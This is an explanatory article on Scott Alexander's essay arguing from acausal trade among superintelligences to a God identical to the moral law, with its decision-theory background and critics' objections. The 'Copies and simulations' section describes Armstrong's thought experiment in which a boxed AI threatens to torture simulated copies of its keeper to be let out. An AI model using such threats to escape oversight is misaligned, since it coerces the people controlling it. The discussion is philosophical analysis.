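# "The Hour I First Believed": Scott Alexander's argument from acausal trade to a God

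## The ideas behind the essay, 2003 to 2017

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published the philosophical essay *The Hour I First Believed* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 1 April 2018. It concerns superintelligences, artificial minds far more capable than any human, each of which controls its own universe. Alexander argues that these minds would bargain with one another without any contact and merge their values, forming a single being identical to the moral law, which he takes to be God.

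Alexander asks the reader to understand five ideas first: acausal trade, values handshakes, counterfactual mugging, simulation capture and the Tegmarkian multiverse. He had already used the phrase "values handshake" in a short story, for a deal in which AIs swap their separate goals for one agreed mixture. The other ideas came from other people, mostly on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew around the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

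### Cooperation without communication

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose once, without talking, to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table lists your payoff first and the other player's second.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns you one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if they cooperate, 0 instead of −1 if they defect). The same is true for the other player, so if you both follow this reasoning, you both get 0 when you could both have had 2. In a repeated game, each player could punish the other's defection in a later round, but a one-shot game has no later rounds.

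In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who reason alike should cooperate even when each would gain by defecting, and he named the idea superrationality. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), gives a simplified version of the experiment that Hofstadter ran on friends and colleagues. Twenty people receive the same letter. Anyone who answers C (cooperate) adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and anyone who answers D (defect) adds $5 to their own. A lone defector collects 19 × $2 + $5 = $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. D is the better answer whatever the rest do, because it always adds $5 to the player's own payoff. But if all twenty think alike, they will all send the same answer, and each will get $38 if that answer is C or $5 if it is D.

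Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how one thinks decisions should be evaluated. A causal decision theorist values an act only by its effects, and sending C costs you $5 without changing anyone else's letter. Oesterheld agrees about the effects but replies that this view leaves out the correlation between your choice and other people's. If you send C, you should expect more of the people who think like you to have sent C as well.

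In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote up timeless decision theory, which also leads to cooperation, but by different reasoning. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places, and chooses the output that would be best given that fact. The same computation runs in an exact copy of the agent, and in anyone who predicts the agent accurately by modelling it in enough detail.

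Acausal trade extends this to agents who may be nothing like each other. On Oesterheld's account, it requires only that each agent has a model of the other and cooperates if and only if the other does. In Alexander's example, two players sit in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. You think of an offer, your opponent sees it in the simulation of you, and you see in your simulation of your opponent that they accept. You both cooperate without exchanging a message. This could lead to an infinite regress, since each model has to contain a model of the modeller, but Oesterheld points to a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues in which programs that know each other's source code can sometimes escape the regress.

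Alexander's essay doesn't name Yudkowsky or his theory, but it draws on Yudkowsky's claim that agents who can predict each other have reason to cooperate even in a single round. Alexander needed something stronger than this claim for counterfactual mugging.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced LessWrong to a puzzle about a perfect predictor called Omega, with stakes of $100 and $10,000. Alexander's version replaces Omega with God and changes the amounts. God tosses a coin. On heads, he asks you for $5. On tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads, and his predictions are always right. The puzzle is whether you pay once the coin has come up heads.

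Before the toss the arithmetic is easy:

- Policy of paying: ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50
- Policy of refusing: $0

Once the coin has landed heads, however, paying only leaves you $5 poorer, because the million was available only if it landed tails. Nesov ruled out the usual ways around the problem. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you could not have bound yourself by a contract, and you will never meet Omega again. He even asked readers to assume a deterministic coin, so that it lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe and no appreciable share of your other selves collects the prize.

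A commenter on Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) argued for refusing to pay. Before the toss, the commenter said, the best rule is to be someone who pays. After it, the best rule is to keep the $100 and become such a person later if more such offers seem likely. Nesov answered that you could adopt any such later rule beforehand, as a clause that takes effect if the coin lands that way, so seeing the result gives you no option that a well-chosen policy lacked. The commenter then restated the puzzle as two programming tasks. A program that prints "1" loses $100 in the first task, and in the second it wins $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability. These are different problems, and the commenter saw no reason why one program had to be best at both. Nesov replied only that the theory was still a work in progress.

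Everyone can agree that designers who build an AI before the coin toss should build it to pay. They disagree about whether that settles what you should do once you have seen heads. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the answers of the main theories. You should refuse under causal decision theory, and also under evidential decision theory, which counts correlations as well as causes. The answer under timeless decision theory "seems undefined", although Yudkowsky argued for paying if the offer is repeated. Updateless decision theory is the only one under which you should pay without that condition, because you choose the best policy for both sides of the coin and then stick to it. Dai introduced that theory in August 2009, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Alexander's pact depends on the updateless answer only at the point where strong superintelligences consider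 giving weak ones more than the weak ones' strength would get them.

### Copies and simulations

Simulation capture is Alexander's name for an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. In the scenario, you have built a superintelligence and locked it in a box, where it can only talk to you. It tells you that it is running a million conscious copies of you and will torture them unless you let it out. You reply that you do not care about copies. The AI adds that it started running the copies five minutes ago and that every copy is hearing this conversation. If it is telling the truth and you cannot tell whether you are a copy, your chance of being the person outside the box is one in 1,000,001.

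So far the argument is about what you should believe, but Alexander goes on to a more speculative version. If a consciousness is a mathematical object, he suggests, then two identical copies of it may be one stream of experience running on two machines. An AI that ran a million copies and then altered them slightly would split the stream and carry 99.9999% of you into its simulation. This version matters more to his argument because it offers a way to move somebody out of a universe that the superintelligence cannot reach. It also rests on a much less certain premise, and Alexander acknowledges that nobody is sure what having two copies of a consciousness means.

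The philosopher Adam Elga had analysed a similar threat in "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when his enemies tell him that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate has the same experiences as he does, and they will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should then give equal credence to being himself and to being the duplicate, which gives him a strong selfish reason to surrender. The paper defends a principle about belief and does not claim that consciousness can move from one body to another.

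Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which the Oxford philosopher published in 2003, involves neither a threat nor a duplicate. Bostrom argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they have the computing power to simulate people like their ancestors.
2. Almost no civilization with that power runs many such simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

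If many civilizations survive and run such simulations, then simulated people with experiences like ours far outnumber unsimulated ones, and we have no evidence that we are among the unsimulated minority. The argument does not establish which proposition is true. Like Elga's and Armstrong's arguments, it moves from "most minds in my situation are simulated or copied" to "I probably am", but Bostrom's simulated people have lives of their own and need not duplicate anybody outside the simulation.

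Alexander uses Armstrong's idea but does not name Bostrom. Curtis Heinen connected the essay to Bostrom in later writing. Alexander comes closest to Bostrom in a closing parenthesis, where he wonders whether we are in a real universe or in a simulation run by his superentity, the single agent that the merged superintelligences amount to. The argument before that parenthesis does not depend on any of Bostrom's three propositions.

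### A trade across all possible worlds

Alexander's argument depends on a bargain between universes, and the other universes come from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically consistent structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. Alexander treats a universe as a set of starting conditions plus rules for how they evolve. He adds that simpler universes exist "more", but gives no formula. A standard choice in algorithmic information theory is a weight of 2⁻ᵏ for an object whose shortest description takes *k* bits, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. The argument depends on some such ordering because a superintelligence cannot model an unordered infinity of universes, but it might start with the simplest and move on to more complex ones.

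Oesterheld notes that such hypotheses complicate decisions, because if everything possible happens somewhere whatever we do, no action seems better than any other. Giving outcomes different weights may solve this problem, since an agent could still care how much weight the good outcomes have. Oesterheld's own proposal doesn't rely on the hypothesis that everything possible happens. It needs only a universe large enough to hold many agents, such as a spatially infinite one.

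The idea that agents in all possible worlds might arrive at a single set of values by trading appeared on LessWrong almost nine years before the essay, in the discussion under Dai's post of 7 June 2009. The post was about the axiom of independence, a rule of expected utility theory which says that your preference between two outcomes in one possible world should not depend on what happens in another. Dai thought the rule fails when you are unsure where in the world you are. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine. Whether you should want vaccine A or vaccine B then depends on which one your copy gets.

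Nesov replied that the problem arises with any kind of uncertainty, not just with copies, because "possible worlds can trade with each other". Another participant flatly rejected this, arguing that the game is over and that money you give up here buys nothing in a branch that never happened. The reply was a simple model in which history forks with equal probability into a world that produces agent A and a world that produces agent B. Each agent can secure U₁ units of what it values itself, or a larger amount U₂ of what the other values. Measured from before the fork, the expected amount for each set of values is U₁/2 if both agents serve themselves and U₂/2 if they serve each other. With U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 10, those amounts are 0.5 and 5. The arithmetic is right, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that the view from before the fork should govern a choice made after it, which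 was the point in dispute over Omega's coin.

Dai's argument starts with two agents in one world who know each other's source code. For each to adopt a common set of preferences amounts to cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Dai applied the same reasoning to agents in different possible worlds, where each has worked out that the other could exist. If this is repeated for every pair, or done once for everybody, "all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents across all possible worlds" should end up with one compromise set of preferences. Dai had been thinking about the topic for some time, and two of his mailing-list posts from 2008 are titled "trade or merge?" and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers".

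Nesov agreed, and applied the idea to human survival. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal, might wipe out humanity before thinking about decision theory. It would later notice that people might have built a friendly AI instead, one that shared human values. It would then set aside part of its world for those values and restore humanity from whatever information was left, as its side of a bargain with the friendly AI that never existed.

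He gave some of the credit to Rolf Nelson, whose 2007 proposal Alexey Turchin describes in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021). Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real rogue AI then couldn't be sure it wasn't in a simulation. Nelson's scheme relies on a threat and on simulations, whereas Nesov's needs only that each side expects the other to keep the bargain.

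Under Nesov's rule, each set of preferences counts, loosely, in proportion to the probability that someone could have launched an AI with those preferences. On the simplest reading, if a friendly AI had a one in ten chance of being launched, human values would have a bargaining weight of about a tenth. Humanity's share comes from the real effect of its efforts to build such an AI, and it gets nothing for being human or for having been there first.

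A commenter called orthonormal doubted this, asking why a paperclip maximizer would consider human values at all when they are a small and very complicated target in a vast space of possible preferences. Someone else objected that if the AI can look back and see that a friendly AI had some chance of being built, it can look further back and see that humanity had some chance of never evolving. Human values would then count for little beside those of all the other minds that might have arisen. Nesov replied that an AI has reason to consider only agents who would help in return, not preferences as such. From the distant past, an AI has too little information to work out what such agents would want, so most of those possibilities average out and favor no particular outcome. A friendly AI that people nearly built shares almost all its history with the paperclip maximizer and would be much easier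 to trade with.

This answer is reasonable for near misses on Earth, but it counts against extending the bargain to strangers in remote universes, because an AI shares no history with them and would have to deduce what they want from first principles. Dai identified another gap. The agents need a rule that turns everyone's preferences, probabilities and resources into one compromise, and he asked whether it had to be "uniquely fair or obvious, so that everyone can agree to it without discussion". Nobody in the thread produced such a rule. Nesov later wrote in the thread that he disagreed with his earlier self, "Nesov_2009", and that it was better to speak only of some morally relevant acausal interaction in which agents pursue their own goals.

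This exchange already contains much of the core logic of Alexander's pact, but no one in it identifies the merged agent with the moral law or explains how that agent could reward people in universes it does not control.

### An older brother, and a weighted sum

Alexander had tried out the bargain in a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written around 2012 and reposted in March 2017. In it, a newly built AI in the galactic core reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any older one could destroy it. So it simulates the oldest and offers terms of surrender. The simulated elder is frightened too, because when it woke it also thought it unlikely to be the oldest. Since neither can be sure it is the stronger, each does better to promise that the stronger will protect the weaker's values. The elder says that some pairs of AIs might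 perform a "values handshake" and adopt the vector average of their two value systems, while others might just leave each other alone in their own star systems.

The elder also demands that AIs spare any biological civilization that might one day build a superintelligence. Alexander later gave the same consideration as one reason his superentity would care about mortals. In the story, though, the demand comes with a threat to destroy any AI that would not have agreed to it. A reader called Loquat objected that an AI thinking this over already exists, so nothing it promises can affect whether it comes into being. This is the same reasoning as refusing to pay Omega the $100. Another reader, aphyer, pointed out that compromise suits an AI with diminishing returns, but that one that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to the certainty of half. This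 is correct if fighting destroys nothing, but if an even contest destroyed one per cent of the universe, such an AI could expect only 49.5% and would do better to accept half.

All of this happens inside one universe, between AIs that may eventually meet. Oesterheld extended the bargain to agents who never will, as a theory of what people ought to do now. He starts from superrationality, so his agents don't need detailed models of one another as long as their decisions correlate. Suppose each of *n* agents can either gain *b* for its own values or give *c* to each of *k* others picked at random. If you choose to give, all the others do too, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of picking you. You can expect to receive *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc*, so you should give whenever *kc* exceeds *b*, with no priority for your own values.

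Real agents differ in their resources and tastes, and for them Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximize the same compromise utility function (a utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent tries to make the expected number as large as possible). He assumes that whenever every collaborator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks them that way too. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 then shows that the compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum,

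*u\** = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

with no weight below zero.

The theorem does not fix the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on itself. Oesterheld argues that favouring oneself wastes gains from trade. For example, two collaborators in symmetrical positions might each at some point choose between *x* for themselves and slightly more than *x* for the other. If both lean towards their own values, they will pass up some chances to give the other more, and both will end up with less than they could have had. He is "moderately confident" that the point holds in general but has no formal proof.

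A compromise that gives agents' utility functions equal weight also needs to put them on a common scale. Multiplying a function by 100 does not change the agent's own choices, but it gives the function a hundred times the influence in the sum. The method Oesterheld considers most promising is variance voting, which rescales the functions so that they all have the same variance. For the bargain to work, agents who cannot communicate would have to arrive independently at the same method, whether this one or another.

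## The argument of April 2018, step by step

Alexander opens *The Hour I First Believed* with a joke about April Fools' Day falling during Passover in 2018. He writes that by Jewish tradition, laypeople should speculate on the nature of God only at Passover, because God is closer then and they might succeed, while by atheist tradition they should do it only on April Fools' Day, so that they can say they were kidding. In a content note above the essay, he warns of "creepy basilisk-adjacent metaphysics" and says that reading on may increase God's ability to blackmail you. "Basilisk" refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. He also thanks "Buck S" for some of the conversations that inspired the argument.

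In wiki notes on *The Hour I First Believed*, Issa Rice points out that the date let Alexander disown the argument if he wished, but then treats everything in the essay as serious. Alexander's comments under the essay leave it unclear whether he was serious. He promised one reader a proof, the following April, of an omniscient "space Dawkins", but he also defended his view of consciousness at some length with no sign of joking.

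### The chain of reasoning

The main argument has eight steps. The note after each one separates what Alexander argues for from what he assumes.

1. In each universe, life arises, develops technology and creates a superintelligence that takes complete control. (Assumed.)
2. These superintelligences cannot affect one another's universes, but each can work out from first principles that the others exist, and can model the simplest ones in full. (Assumed, given the Tegmarkian multiverse.)
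3. Superintelligences with something to offer each other will trade acausally. (Argued, from the prisoner's dilemma between players who can simulate each other.)
4. A values handshake is more efficient than a great many separate trades. (Argued, by analogy with two AIs that meet in one universe.)
5. Joining a pact to adopt common values always serves a superintelligence's own goals better than staying out, so every sane one joins. (The claim about goals is assumed, and the rest follows from it.)
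6. Strong members may give weak members more weight than their strength would earn. (Argued, from counterfactual mugging, but only as a possibility.)
7. If they do, the pact will maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join. (Inferred from step 6.)
8. Maximizing total utility is the moral law. (Assumed, with an appeal to utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, and "probably" to contractarians, who derive morality from what people would agree to.)

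Alexander concludes that there is an all-powerful, logically necessary superentity that spans all possible universes and whose nature is identical to the moral law.

In Alexander's example for step 3, superintelligence A wants to protect all sentient beings, and superintelligence B, in another universe, wants paperclips. B spares a small, undeveloped civilization in its own universe, and in return A makes paperclips out of an uninhabited star. Each gives up something it values little for something it values more. But a thousand superintelligences form 499,500 pairs, and each pair might have many such trades to make. Alexander thinks they would do better to agree once on common values than to negotiate each trade.

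### Paperclips and thumbtacks

Alexander illustrates the values handshake with an example of two AIs in the same universe. Humans build one that wants to turn everything into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants to turn everything into thumbtacks. The AIs expand until they meet. Both calculate that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance.

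The two AIs have several reasons not to fight. The loser would lose everything, and both sides would spend resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it. An AI facing defeat might even destroy the universe, for example by setting off vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would wreck everything it reached. And if both sides can predict who would win, they learn nothing by fighting.

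The two AIs could divide the universe instead, but Alexander thinks that AIs that trusted each other would prefer to merge. Each would replace its own programming with that of a child superintelligence whose design they had agreed on beforehand. The child would aim for a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. The first of two advantages he gives over partition is that the child can put every resource to its best use without trading. Suppose each half of the universe holds a ton of one ore that yields three paperclips or one thumbtack, and a ton of another that yields one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If the AIs split the universe equally and don't trade, they can make four paperclips and four thumbtacks. A merged AI can make six of each from the same ore.

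The other advantage of merging is that outsiders can't turn the AIs against each other. A reader called beleester pointed out in the comments on *The Hour I First Believed* that a newcomer could offer one of two allied AIs 75% of the universe to betray its partner, but couldn't make that offer to a merged AI, which has no partner.

Most of these reasons no longer apply when the two AIs live in separate universes. They cannot fight, no third party can reach both of them, and neither can destroy the other's home. Efficiency is the only advantage left, since one universe may be better suited to making paperclips and the other to making thumbtacks. The 60–40 split also loses its basis, because it came from the odds of winning a war that can no longer happen. When Alexander turns to the pact, he describes weaker members as having "less to contribute". Contribution is a natural replacement for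 military strength, but he does not explain how to measure it.

### Three rules for combining values

Alexander's argument uses three different rules for combining values, and they can give very different results. In the paperclip example, each party's goals count in proportion to its strength. When Alexander introduces the pact, its members adopt values "based on the average" of all their values. When he reaches the moral law, the pact maximizes total utility.

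In this example, three universes have superintelligences with strengths in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10, and populations of one billion, one billion and eight billion. The table shows how much weight each universe's values would get if everyone's utility were on the same scale.

| Rule | First universe | Second universe | Third universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| By strength | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Average, one share per superintelligence | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
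| Total utility, one share per inhabitant | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If only the superintelligences count, the total is three times the average, so maximizing the total also maximizes the average. The total-utility rule differs from a plain average only if the inhabitants count too, and they must count for the result to be what utilitarians mean by the moral law. Rice found this step unclear for the same reason. If every entity counts, those that breed fastest get the largest share, but if each universe has one representative, the result isn't quite the moral law that Alexander wanted.

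Alexander first says the pact maximizes the total utility of all the entities "willing to join the pact", but he drops this condition in the next sentence, where he identifies this maximizing with the moral law. The omission hides one difference between the pact and utilitarianism, which would also count the suffering of a being that could never join a pact.

The move away from strength depends on counterfactual mugging, the puzzle in which you pay $5 because you might have won $1,000,000. Alexander links it to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. In Alexander's version, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor person says they resolved beforehand to give charity if they were rich, but only to someone who would have done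 the same. The question is whether the rich person will now give. Alexander admits that he skips over some complications, such as whether the poor person can really predict the other's thoughts, and whether they made the resolution before they knew they were poor. Strong superintelligences might reason the same way and give the weak more weight, and he adds that this might also make the pact's values easier to calculate.

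Counterfactual mugging, however, offers a large gain for a small loss, whereas an equal split between superintelligences leaves their expected share of resources unchanged. Suppose that two superintelligences control 90% and 10% of their joint resources, and that each could equally well have been the other. Each has an expected share of 50% whether they keep what their strength gives them (½ × 90% + ½ × 10%) or split everything equally. The equal split is better only for an AI with diminishing returns, as a reader had said of the compromise in Alexander's short story. If an AI values a share at its square root, for example, the average value is about 0.63 when each keeps its own share and about 0.71 when they split equally. This step therefore works as a kind of insurance, and will appeal only to superintelligences that want it. Rice also objected that some superintelligences may be weak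 in every version of events, perhaps because their goals are very complicated. The strong then have no counterfactual case in which to collect from them.

### Why the superentity would care about mortals

The superentity has no direct power in a universe that no member of the pact controls, which seems to include ours. It can still simulate such a universe and know everything that happens there. Alexander gives three reasons why it would take an interest in the inhabitants:

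- Mortal species with altruistic values will have built many of its members, so some of the values in the mixture will be directly altruistic.
- Mortals may one day build a superintelligence that joins the pact and is fond of its creators. Its terms for joining may include that the superentity has already treated them kindly, since acausal trade lets you "bargain backwards in time".
- Mortals may have provisional membership of the pact. If they do the superentity's will in a universe that it cannot reach, it may do what it can for them in the universes that it controls.

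These three reasons cover different people. The altruistic values would benefit everybody, however they behave. The bargain on behalf of creators helps only species that will build a superintelligence of the right kind. Only provisional membership makes a person's treatment depend on their conduct, so it is the only reason that leads to anything like divine judgement.

The superentity would reward mortals through simulation capture. It would run a thousand copies of a person, which in Alexander's view would move 1,000/1,001 of that person's consciousness into the simulation, and then alter the simulation as it saw fit. He thinks this would be "metaphysically simplest" at the exact moment of death, when none of the person's consciousness would be left behind. Mortals who foresaw this would have a motive to obey. They could not perform a full values handshake, but they could try to become as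 much like the superentity as possible. Alexander compares this to Roko's basilisk, except that a being identical to the moral law only asks people to be good.

Alexander ends with three theses. The first is that there is an all-powerful, all-knowing, logically necessary entity that is identical to the moral law. The second is that this entity watches everything on Earth and takes a specific interest in whether humans behave well and obey its rules. The third is that it may be able to reward rule-followers after they die and to "disincentivize" rule-breakers. In the first thesis, he also describes the entity as "spawning" all possible worlds, probably a slip for "spanning", because nothing in the argument involves it creating a universe.

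In a closing parenthesis, Alexander concedes that the reality may be more complex. Some superintelligence might be simulating various combinations of values to find out which superintelligences make good bargaining partners. If Alexander is kind to a beggar, he might persuade millions of distant minds that are "somehow beggar-like" to be friendlier to values that are "somehow Scott-like". He writes that he still needs to think this part through.

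### Whether the copy is you

The afterlife is a reward only if the person in the simulation is the person who died. The first commenter on *The Hour I First Believed*, RavenclawPrefect, thought that Alexander gave consciousness "too much mystical power", and asked whether building a perfect replica of you on the Moon would at once make you half as conscious on Earth. If so, a friend near Alpha Centauri could signal to you faster than light by making and destroying replicas of someone on Earth while you watched that person's consciousness rise and fall.

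Alexander replied that only patterns of information flow can be conscious, not matter, which is why he is the same person as a few years ago although his atoms have changed. A copy on the Moon that receives the same sensations is therefore still him, and once their experiences differ, each has an equal claim to be his future self. He rejected the signalling argument because simulating someone requires up-to-date information about them, which cannot travel faster than light. RavenclawPrefect answered that the two friends could agree on a design for a mind before they parted.

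Another reader, Placid Platypus, defended Alexander on this point by comparing the copies to a blog post that two people have open. The post is not divided between their screens, and when one person closes the tab, the other doesn't get any more of it. This comparison removes the faster-than-light signal, but it also rules out the idea that 99.9% of you could be in the simulation. A commenter called rahien.din reached the same conclusion about the odds, arguing that identical copies count as one consciousness, however many there are. If the superentity then altered all thousand copies in the same way, there would be two streams of experience, one inside the simulation and one outside it.

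Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argued that identical brains have separate experiences. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm, and in an infinite universe, where chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could cause or prevent any pain. The argument is at least as strong in a multiverse where every consistent universe exists, because the bliss that a superentity simulated for you would already exist without its help (though perhaps "less", on Alexander's ordering). If Bostrom is right, a thousand copies have a thousand separate experiences, but running them doesn't move any experience out of the original.

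Bostrom leaves personal identity aside, and a copy with its own stream of experience might still be you. Chalmers (2014) sets out the main positions in *Mind Uploading*. The copy is somebody else if survival requires the same living brain or body, but it may be you if survival requires the right psychological continuity. On a closest-continuer theory, you survive as whatever later being is most closely related to you. This would explain why Alexander wants the transfer to happen at death, because your body is the closest continuer while it lives and the simulation can take its place once it dies. But a thousand equally close copies would tie, so the superentity might do better to run only one. Chalmers is unsure which theory is right. He leans towards thinking people could survive an upload that destroyed the brain, but he would hesitate before trying it.

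### Copying at the moment of death

Two commenters, petealexharris and Dacyn, objected that universes share no common time, so nothing in another universe can happen exactly as you die. They are right about Alexander's wording, but his idea doesn't require a common time. He could mean that the simulation continues from the state of your brain at death, whenever the superentity runs it.

Rice considered that reading and found a different problem. To obtain your state at death, the superentity must already have simulated your life up to that point. On Alexander's own view of copies, your consciousness would then have been in the simulation all along and would not move there when you die. You could also be the simulated version now, in which case the afterlife would just begin when the simulation stops following the original.

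That is closer to the situation of Dr. Evil, who cannot tell whether he is himself or his duplicate. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, supports equal odds with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Al and the duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. Elga claims that Al's credence in heads should be 10% when he wakes, and that it should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al. It should also stay there if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Write HA for "heads and I am Al", TD for "tails and I am the duplicate", and so on. The two conditional claims give

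P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)],

so P(TA) = P(TD), and each is half of 90%, or 45%. P(HA) must then be 5%, which leaves 5% for HD. Al should be exactly 50% confident that he is Al.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson replied that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty by treating unknown odds as known and equal. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* presents the derivation as circular, because only someone who already accepted equal odds would accept all of its premises. If either criticism is right, you can't work out how likely you are to be a copy by counting the copies.

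Even Elga applies the odds only among people you are confident exist. He calls it absurd to extend them to every situation you can't distinguish from your own, since you would then have to take being a brain in a vat as seriously as being yourself. Dr. Evil can be confident that his duplicate exists because he knows that his enemies never send misleading messages. A reader of Alexander's essay has only its premises as grounds for believing that the superentity's copies exist. On the simplest reckoning, someone who gave those premises a 1% chance of being true should put the chance of being one of the copies at no more than about 1%.

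### Rewards, threats and unknown rules

One commenter, apparently Armstrong, called "simulation capture" an excellent name for his idea. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead credited the idea to Elga's paper. He added that you benefit from responding to rewards, because you then get offered them, but not from responding to threats of torture, because you then get tortured with some probability. An agent that can predict you has no reason to threaten you if it knows you will not give in. Christiano concluded only that rewards seem "somewhat more likely to work", but this favours heaven over hell in Alexander's third thesis. It also suggests an answer to the warning in Alexander's content note, which is to be someone God would gain nothing by blackmailing.

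Rewards raise a separate problem because a mortal cannot check that the superentity will keep its side of the bargain. Two superintelligences can check each other by simulation, but here only the superentity can check. The commenter FreeRangeDaniel argued that the stronger agent should defect, since the other side cannot detect it. Your conduct depends on whether you expect a reward, and you would expect it just as much if it never came. Alexander could answer that a being identical to the moral law would be just, and he does assume that its decisions will be fair and decent. But a being that maximized total utility would also have a reason to give a good afterlife to people who had disobeyed it. The afterlife would then come from its benevolence, and provisional membership would add little.

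Mortals would also need to know what the superentity wants. A reader called tcheasdfjkl had expected the essay to explain religions' odd rules by suggesting that some of the merged superintelligences might care about universal happiness and others about people not eating shellfish. Alexander replied that he had thought of this but could see no way for God to communicate His utility function to our universe, so we could be right about it only by coincidence. Another reader, Jaskologist, suggested that aliens had already built a superintelligence in our universe and that it was sending us revelations. But the superentity would then have a member there and would not need to work through the dead.

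Ben Thompson illustrated the problem with a short dialogue in which a mortal contacts the superentity through a simulator and asks what its values are. It answers that the simulation is too crude to tell him, and that it will reward mortals only as far as their values agree with its own. Alexander's essay contains a reply to this. Mortals need no message, because the superentity wants what morality requires, and they can work that out for themselves. But this holds only if the pact maximizes total utility. If its members instead combine their values by strength, the superentity will want whatever mixture of paperclips, thumbtacks and other things the strongest members want, and a mortal who tried to please it would have almost no way of knowing how.

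## Objections to the pact and to its morality, 2018 to 2022

Alexander's pact could exist without the afterlife, but only if superintelligences in separate universes can predict one another. Several of the 332 comments under *The Hour I First Believed* dispute that assumption, as does an article Curtis Heinen published in an undergraduate philosophy journal four years later.

### Can they predict each other?

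A commenter, Peter Gerdes, described two players who cannot both predict correctly. In the simplest version, A does the opposite of what it predicts B will do, and B does what it predicts A will do. If both predictions were correct, B's choice would have to be both the same as A's and the opposite of it. Gerdes concluded that anyone who assumes perfect mutual prediction implicitly excludes players like these, and might as well assume that both players believe in cooperating.

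RavenclawPrefect replied that Alexander needs less than this. You simulate only your opponent's brain, without the computer beside it, so you can talk to the simulated opponent while your real opponent has the same conversation with a simulated you. Two people talking in a room produce no contradiction, whatever their strategies. But beleester pointed out that a person can promise to cooperate throughout a conversation and then defect, whereas Alexander had claimed that you need no trust because you already know what your opponent will do.

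To know that, you would have to simulate your opponent's computer as well, and as Yaleocon noted, that computer is simulating yours. This infinite regress threatens any acausal trade, and another reader, jonm, applied it to whole universes. If superintelligences A and B each have finite memory, they can't both simulate each other in full, because each would need more memory than the other has.

One-way simulation avoids the regress, but it isn't enough for a bargain. A reader called sammy observed that a superintelligence in a universe with complex physics might simulate simpler universes, but the superintelligences there could not simulate it in return, so these potential partners could never know about it. Since Alexander holds that simpler universes exist "more", the pact might lose little by leaving out the most complex ones, though nobody knows where our own universe ranks in complexity.

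### Proofs and leaps of faith

Two other commenters, youzicha and Dacyn, answered that you can predict a program without running it, by proving something about what it will do. They were referring to "Löbian" cooperation, named after a theorem in logic. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that can read each other's source code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem bound to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate, for the following reason:

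1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If P has a proof, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the source code, so the logical system that the FairBots use can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. So P has a proof. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

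This approach also removes Gerdes's contradiction, because a search for a proof can fail. Suppose A, the contrarian, defects if it can prove that B will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. B cooperates if it can prove that A will, and otherwise defects. If there were a proof that A cooperates, B would cooperate, A could prove that B cooperates, and A would defect. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a sound system contains no such proof. B therefore defects, A finds no proof that B will cooperate, and A cooperates. This outcome is consistent, and with the usual payoffs A loses one point while B gains three.

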